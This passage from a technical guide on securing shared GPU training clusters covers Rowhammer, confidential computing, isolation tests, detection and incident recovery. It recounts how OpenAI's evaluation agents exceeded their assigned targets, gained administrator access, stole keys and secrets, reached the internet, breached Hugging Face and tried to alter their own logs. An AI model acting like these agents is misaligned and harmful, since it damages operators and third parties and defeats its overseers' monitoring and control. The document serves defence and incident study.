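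The result matters less for the largest training clusters because the vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, which is built into the GPU's package. Lin and colleagues found no flips on any HBM card they tested in either study. That doesn't prove those cards are safe, because a better access pattern might work, as happened between GPUHammer and GPUThor. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's guidance lists several GPU generations that may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell.

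All of these are laboratory demonstrations. The published accounts of the Hugging Face, OpenAI and Ray intrusions describe stolen credentials, exposed interfaces and software flaws, not attacks on GPU memory, so an operator should address those weaknesses first. But attackers can quickly adopt a demonstrated technique, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the researchers would release their code on 15 November 2026.

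Error correction is still worth using on affected cards because it defeats the weaker attacks, though it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent in the 2025 tests. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) reports that GPUThor has not been assigned a vulnerability number, so administrators can't rely on scanners that look up flaws by number. The safest choice is to keep strangers' jobs off these cards unless each tenant has a whole machine. Even then, an attacker who gains root can try to reach shared storage, so the file server still needs its own controls.

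### Confidential computing

All the separation described so far depends on the people who run the machine. A company that rents GPUs may also want to keep its weights from the cloud provider's administrators, or from an attacker who has taken over the provider's hypervisor. Confidential computing uses the processor's hardware to protect the weights from both.

The customer's job runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never receives. On supported NVIDIA GPUs, the system also encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same machine. Sources differ on the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say the data in it is encrypted, while Lee and colleagues treat that memory as trusted because it sits inside the GPU's package, where tampering is hard.

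Before sending any data, the customer can use remote attestation to check the machine. The processor measures the software that starts in the virtual machine, essentially by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that can be traced back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a similar report. If both reports are valid and the measurement matches the expected software, the customer sends the key that decrypts the weights or dataset.

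A valid attestation report proves that particular software started on genuine hardware but, like a signature on a container image, doesn't prove that the software is safe. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that a trusted computer can guarantee that an output came from running a given program on a given input. A malicious package in the approved image would still run inside the protected machine, where it could read the decrypted weights. The start-up measurement also doesn't cover a hostile dataset that the job loads later.

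Confidential computing would help against an attacker who escapes from another tenant's virtual machine and gains control of the host. The attacker could still shut down the customer's job but shouldn't be able to read its memory. Confidential computing wouldn't have stopped the first steps of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the company's genuine loader opened a hostile file.

Asad and Grunseid measured the 10 to 13 per cent training overhead on eight GPUs, using a 41-billion-parameter model trained with 16-bit numbers and a second, tuned model. When they trained the same 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers, confidential computing increased the time per step from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds, an overhead of 24 per cent. The 16-bit version took 15.8 seconds per step under confidential computing, so 8-bit training, which people normally choose for speed, was slower.

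Confidential computing currently blocks network cards from moving data directly into GPU memory, so traffic between machines must pass through the CPUs. The slowdown for a run on thousands of GPUs could therefore be much larger than these single-machine figures. Confidential computing also disables detailed GPU profiling to prevent leaks, which makes performance problems harder to find.

Physical attacks have weakened the guarantee against the provider. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic. Current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to one physical location and uses the overlap to extract data. Fixing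 this weakness requires new processor hardware, and *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for it unrealistic in 2026.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail's most serious result was obtaining an Intel key used in attestation. Someone with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected machine appear genuine, and *πCreds* (2026) concludes that such a theft completely invalidates attestation. Attackers do not always need physical access, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes using software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation keys on one generation of AMD server processors.

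Manufacturers of confidential GPUs don't claim that their products resist physical attacks. A remote attacker or ordinary co-tenant can't install a device in a server, but a data-centre technician might. Customers who rent these GPUs therefore still have to trust the provider's locks, staff vetting and maintenance records. An organisation that owns its cluster and worries mainly about hostile files usually benefits more from spending the money on better job isolation than on confidential GPUs.

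### The price of idle GPUs

Suppose a job needs two GPUs and the operator gives it a whole node with eight. The other six, or 75 per cent of the node's GPUs, sit idle. If a fifth of the cluster's nodes run such jobs, 15 per cent of all its GPUs are idle.

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the six idle GPUs cost $18 an hour, or about $158,000 if they sit idle all year. For the operator to break even, the extra separation would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $10 million loss by 1.6 percentage points, though nobody can estimate that chance precisely.

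Operators can often separate tenants without leaving as many GPUs idle. Lincoln Laboratory reserves each node for a user rather than a single job, so one researcher can fill a node with four two-GPU jobs. An operator could also reserve nodes by team, which leaves fewer GPUs idle but lets team members' jobs share a kernel. Or it could divide the node into virtual machines with two GPUs each, which gives tenants separate kernels, though they still share the hypervisor and the physical machine.

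Giving a job a whole node is easiest to justify when it runs strangers' code or handles weights whose loss would be very damaging. It also makes sense where the GPUs are vulnerable to bit-flip attacks or the operator can't patch kernels quickly. If a team's members can already read one another's data and weights, separate nodes add little protection between them, so sharing is reasonable.

### When a machine changes hands

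A tenant who rents a whole physical machine usually has root on it, and may be able to change its firmware as well as its operating system. Firmware is built-in software that starts before the operating system or runs independently of it, and the motherboard, management controller, network cards, disks and GPUs all have it. Reinstalling the operating system won't remove a firmware change, so the next tenant's job could run on hardware that a previous tenant still controls.

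The best protection is hardware that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer and refuses old versions with known flaws. After each tenant leaves, the operator moves the machine to an isolated network, resets the management controller's accounts and settings, and compares the firmware with approved versions. Where possible, this check should use a separate security chip or an external connection, because altered firmware could report a false version number. If the operator can't check a component, they can reinstall its firmware or reserve the machine for one tenant.

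Deleting a tenant's files often removes only the record of where they are on the disk, leaving the data in place. Overwriting isn't reliable on solid-state drives either, because they move data around and keep spare areas that the operating system can't reach. Most modern drives have a built-in command that erases these areas too. The operator can also encrypt each tenant's disk with a separate key and destroy every copy of the key when the tenant leaves. Destroying the key takes seconds even for a very large drive, but it works only if the disk was encrypted from the start and the tenant never had a chance to copy the key.

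The operator should also clear main memory and GPU memory, then install a fresh operating system from a trusted image. If any step fails, the machine should stay out of service. That may leave eight GPUs idle for a few hours, which is a small loss compared with exposing the previous customer's model weights to the next customer.

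## Testing isolation, detecting intrusions and recovering

After setting up these controls, an operator still has to test whether they work. The most direct test is to act as a tenant and try to bypass them.

### Acceptance tests from an ordinary job

In an acceptance test, the operator tries to do something the cluster should refuse. The operator creates two test tenants, puts harmless files and a small listening program in one, and runs the tests from an ordinary job in the other. The storage checks described earlier can run in the same job.

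| Boundary | Attempted access | Expected refusal | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container and node | Request a privileged pod | Admission control rejects the pod | The API server's audit log names the user and the rule |
| Job and node credentials | Request the node's credentials from the metadata service | The connection fails, or the service returns only the pod's own identity | The network log names the pod and the address |
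| Job and control plane | List the secrets in the other tenant's Kubernetes namespace | The API server answers "forbidden" | The audit log names the service account |
| Job and scheduler | Cancel the other tenant's Slurm job | The controller refuses | The controller's log names the user and the job |
| User and compute node | Log in to a node where the tester has no job | The login module refuses the session | The node's login log names the user |
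| Tenant and tenant | Connect to the other tenant's listening program | The connection fails | The network log gives both addresses |
| Cluster and internet | Contact an outside server that the operator owns | The connection fails and nothing reaches the server | The outer firewall's log gives the source and destination |
| Job and package mirror | Ask the mirror to fetch from an address the tester chose | The mirror refuses | The mirror's log names the job |
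| GPU and GPU | On a shared node, open a GPU that belongs to another job | The kernel denies access | Often none, unless the operator records failed attempts to open devices |
| One job and the next | Use a finished job's credential | The service rejects it as expired | The service's log names the old job |

An isolation test only partly passes if the system blocks an attempt without logging it, because an attacker could keep trying unnoticed. According to Elastic, the agent that broke into Hugging Face first tried to make the dataset loader contact a cloud metadata service, but the loader's list of permitted addresses blocked it. The agent then turned to local files. An alert on the blocked attempts could have reached someone before the agent first succeeded in reading a file.

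Each test also needs a matching attempt that should succeed. If a second job in the listening program's own tenant can't connect to it either, the program is probably down, and the refused cross-tenant connection isn't evidence of isolation.

Tests run from an ordinary job check only the outermost barrier, so the operator should repeat the network and credential tests as root on a spare node, as with the storage checks.

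One round of tests isn't enough because, as OpenAI points out, gaps often appear later through human error or several unrelated changes over days or weeks. The operator can run the tests every night and after each change to the cluster, and treat an unexpected success as a possible intrusion until someone explains it.

These tests cover only the routes someone thought to list. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments. Such tools need at least as much confinement as the jobs they test, since the company's red-team agents later escaped from hardened virtual machines.

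### NIST's security overlay for HPC

Many public HPC centres also have to meet a formal standard. NIST SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls, and its moderate baseline selects the controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm. SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) is an overlay that adapts that baseline to HPC by adding guidance or discussion to 60 controls.

Many of the changes are for performance reasons. In the 2025 draft, Guo and colleagues note that a parallel job may record the same event on many nodes, and that heavy logging can slow the whole system. They let centres drop some events where the risk is tolerable. The management zone has the highest priority for detailed logging, followed by the access zone, with the storage and computing zones last. This order protects the scheduler well, but a compromised training job starts in the computing zone,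 where the logs may be least detailed.

Malware scanning changed for a similar reason. The slides *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) list antivirus scanning among the controls that don't suit HPC, because the file systems are too large to scan. The draft recommends scanning programs as they run, and relies on users' own computers to scan data before it reaches the cluster. A dataset that a job downloads directly from a model hub never passes through a user's computer, which is one more reason to have an intake service.

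The draft also limits integrity checks to system software and firmware, leaving out software that users install and data they manage. Guo and colleagues consider regular checks of a whole parallel file system infeasible. A centre could therefore follow the guidance without checking a team's shared Python environment or its checkpoints. Recording a hash for each finished checkpoint takes much less work than scanning the whole file system, and it covers some of the files an attacker would most want to change.

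Guo and colleagues also allow more flexibility in patching. They recognise that a long job may run past the deadline by which a centre must normally install a patch, and write that such jobs need "special handling", which they leave each centre to define. If a kernel flaw has a public exploit, the centre should interrupt the job to install the patch.

A centre that complies with the overlay has considered each control and can explain its decisions. Two compliant centres may still differ greatly because the guidance leaves much to local judgement. Guo and colleagues also write in the draft that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay, based on this one. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that one tenant's job can't read another's files, but the acceptance tests check this directly.

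### The 64-machine cluster after repairs

The operator of the 64-machine cluster has fixed its three weaknesses. Jobs run in unprivileged containers, each team has its own export, and each token is short-lived and works for one purpose. An attacker who takes over a team A job now gets 2 of the 10 assets (that team's checkpoints and token files) instead of all 10. The next table shows what happens if some of the fixes fail.

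| What has gone wrong | Assets reached from a team A job | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | The job needs these files to do its work |
| All teams share one export again | 2 | Without root, the attacker can't pose as another user |
| The attacker gets root on the node | 2 | The node can mount only team A's export |
| Both of the above | 8 | Root can pose as any user on the shared export, but the stolen tokens can't change the registry or administer the API |
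| The job holds a cluster-administrator token | 10 | The attacker can start jobs as any team and read the registry's password from the cluster's secrets |

Finding and removing tokens with broad permissions should come first. An administrator token in the job is enough to undo the other repairs, and removing it usually takes an afternoon of changing permissions and no new hardware.

Fixing either the container or the export keeps the count at 2. An operator who can fix only one this month should probably choose the export, because the file server enforces it from outside the node, whereas the container depends on a kernel that may have an undiscovered flaw. Both are worth fixing eventually, because an attacker would then need both to fail.

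The count can also mislead, because it stays at 2 after one of these barriers fails. An operator who watched only the count would not learn of the first failure until the second barrier also failed and the count jumped to 8. Each barrier therefore needs its own test, including the test with root access on a spare node.

### Signals of a compromised worker

Even with every repair in place, an attacker can take over a job, and the operator needs to notice. Elastic compared the public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion with the detection rules it sells. Four kinds of signal are especially useful on a training cluster:

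- A worker starts a shell or a download tool. A dataset converter should run its converter and little else.
- A job contacts the metadata service, or searches its environment and files for credentials.
- A service account makes control-plane calls it has never made before. It might ask the API server what it is allowed to do, list secrets, or request a token for another account.
- Someone creates a privileged pod, or one that mounts the node's directories, outside the short list of approved system services.

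Elastic replayed the intrusion through its own product with mock data and doesn't claim its rules would catch every variant. The exercise shows that the intrusion's steps leave recognisable traces, but it doesn't show how quickly a busy team would have found them.

These traces are hard to spot on research clusters because researchers routinely open shells, install packages, run unfamiliar programs and make many mistakes. Suppose a cluster runs 5,000 research jobs a day and 30 per cent of them start a shell for ordinary reasons. An alert on every shell would produce 1,500 false alarms a day. The same alert on 200 conversion workers, which never need a shell, should produce almost none. Giving each kind of worker a single narrow task makes it easier to monitor as well as to confine.

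For general research jobs, alerts should focus on how a program uses credentials and where it connects. Elastic advises operators to filter out known noise by parent process, but to keep credential and network alerts on even for approved tools. Installing a package in a notebook need not trigger an alert, but a notebook suddenly listing the cluster's secrets should.

Automated attackers produce far more activity than a person could, and Hugging Face told Fortune that they increase the volume of evidence defenders must interpret. Elastic lists some of their odd habits, such as repeating a command seconds after it worked and following skilled steps with malformed ones. These habits can help an analyst recognise an agent, but they are weak grounds for an alert on their own because a researcher's script may look much the same.

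### Decoy credentials and outside logs

A decoy credential is a token or password that no legitimate program uses. The operator leaves it where a thief would look, such as a worker's environment, a home directory or the cluster's secrets. It should grant no access, but the service that checks it raises an alarm when anyone tries to use it. If every decoy is different, the alarm also shows which job or machine the thief took it from.

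Decoy credentials are well suited to detecting agents like OpenAI's, which tested credentials soon after finding them. According to OpenAI, the agents first read a Hugging Face worker's environment at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and ran their first command on a worker at 16:07. If an agent had found a decoy in that environment and tried it during those eleven and a half hours, Hugging Face could have learned of the theft before any hostile code ran. OpenAI is now adding decoys and similar tripwires to its own research clusters.

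A thief who only copies files will never set off a decoy, and a careful one may recognise and avoid a common type of decoy. The alarm should go off only when someone uses what is in a decoy file, because backup programs and secret scanners read these files all the time.

Logs have to be sent off the cluster as soon as they are written, because an attacker with root on a node can delete its local records or falsify its readings, as the miners with the altered GPU library did. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or change their own message logs during evaluations, though the attempts it observed didn't affect the copies that its graders and monitors used.

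The log store should have separate credentials and accept new entries without letting the cluster's administrators change old ones. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets service, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring, but allowing such credentials only to send data would limit what a thief could do with them.

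Nodes without local disks also have nowhere lasting to keep their records if the central log service stops, as Guo and colleagues point out in their draft. An attacker might cause such an outage to avoid leaving records, so a node that stops sending logs should trigger an alarm too.

### OpenAI's alerts in June and July 2026

OpenAI's timeline shows how an organisation can receive warnings and still respond late. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board in Artifactory, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory.

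On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

They had identified the cause correctly. An evaluation that tests hacking will produce suspicious traffic, which probably made the alert look less serious. But Artifactory wasn't one of the targets the agents were assigned to attack. Responders to such an alert need to check whether the activity has crossed a boundary, even when they know which job caused it.

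Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating a new alert found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The incident response leaders still didn't know how significant the message board was.

On 6 July, the rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. This showed that the repairs had closed some known routes, but the attempts were also a sign that something in the research environment was still trying to find a route out. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC.

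OpenAI detected the wider intrusion on 19 July, after an alert about unusual identity requests from Artifactory's accounts. The table compares the speed of the agents with the speed of the response.

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| From the port-sweep alert to finding the administrator-level compromise | 8 days |
| From regaining internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July | 11.5 days |
| From running a command on one Hugging Face worker to control of several clusters | Under 13 hours |
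| From the 19 July alert to the agents' reading of 956 secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| From the same alert to the agents' gaining root on a node | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| From the same alert to responders' starting to stop the evaluations | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The delay before the final alert did the most harm, because the whole Hugging Face intrusion happened during it. The response on 19 July was fairly quick by ordinary standards, but the agents gained most of their access inside OpenAI's cloud during that response.

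OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the teams it pages can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that timetable, the run on 19 July would have stopped by about 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. However, the rule applies to monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and the July alert came from a conventional security tool.

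OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is the company's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for. Reasoning monitors also don't help with ordinary training jobs or human intruders, which produce no reasoning text to monitor.

### The order of recovery

Once responders have confirmed an intrusion, they should first cut the attacker's access by blocking outside connections at a firewall the attacker can't control, stopping new jobs, and disabling any account that can change the network. They should try to close every known route at once, since an attacker who loses one may switch to another. noze dates the last recorded action against Hugging Face to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

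Responders should preserve evidence before cleaning anything. They can isolate a node without switching it off, copy its memory and disk, and store the copies outside the cluster with their hashes. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. This match was one of the first signs that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion.

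Others may need the evidence too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Copies of the evidence will contain working passwords and keys, so access to them should be tightly restricted. Automated analysis can speed up the investigation. Hugging Face says its own AI agents reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the usual days.

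The operator next replaces the signing keys, before revoking any tokens. An attacker who still has the signing key can replace every token the operator revokes, and any token the operator issues under the old key will stop working when the key changes. OpenAI's agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a copy that the earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the cache and used it to make themselves administrators again, which revoking tokens between those dates wouldn't have prevented.

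In a planned key change, services often accept both the old and new keys for a while so that running jobs can continue. During an intrusion, they have to reject the old key immediately, even though some jobs will fail. The operator should create the new key on a machine the attacker never reached, then give new tokens only to nodes that are known to be clean.

The operator then rebuilds the nodes from a trusted image. Deleting the attacker's known programs isn't enough, because an attacker with root access may have hidden others. The control plane needs rebuilding too. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories. The company then began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

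Restoring a backup can also restore an intruder's access. Agents had created administrator accounts in Artifactory on 26 June, so a backup from 1 July would have included those accounts, even though nobody found the compromise until 5 July. The operator has to establish when the intrusion began and restore a backup made before then, or recreate the settings from reviewed files.

Finally, the operator verifies container images and checkpoints against hashes stored outside the cluster. If an image doesn't match, the build service can rebuild it. A checkpoint is harder to replace, because only more training can reproduce it. HPC centres often don't back up users' data. Guo and colleagues suggest in their draft that centres teach users to copy their results promptly to outside archives. A team that keeps one verified checkpoint a day on separate storage would lose at most about a day of training.

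It is safest to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the intrusion. If the attacker was inside the job, later checkpoints may contain altered weights even when their hashes match, because the job may have computed those hashes after the weights were changed. The operator should rerun the acceptance tests before any tenant's job returns to the cluster.

### Stopping a large run

Responders may hesitate to stop a training run that costs millions of dollars. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a run like Beam's on 6,144 GPUs costs about $18,400 an hour. After a 30-minute pause, the run would take about an hour to return to full speed and, with hourly checkpoints, would repeat an average of half an hour of work. Those two hours would cost about $37,000.

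Three false alarms during the 21.9-day run would cost about $111,000, or 1.1 per cent of its computing time. A full rebuild would cost about $1.3 million for three idle days, but an early pause may make one unnecessary.

If responders suspect theft and the run's files and packages are already on the cluster, they can often start by blocking its outside connections and suspending its upload credential while the GPUs keep working. If an attacker may be altering the weights or may have root on a node, responders have to stop the run, and it shouldn't save a final checkpoint over the last good one.

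The person on call needs the authority to stop a run at any hour without first persuading its owner. The owner has a deadline and will tend to assume the alert is a false alarm, and the manager who could settle the disagreement may be asleep. OpenAI now lets its on-call responders end an experiment, and is working on a system that stops an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. It is also defining who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

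Restarting a job should be harder than stopping it. A reasonable rule is that one responder can pause any job, but a restart needs approval from someone outside the team that owns it, after that person has seen the cause of the alert and the new test results. At OpenAI, the approver would have had to ask why something tried three times on 6 July to get out through the rebuilt service.
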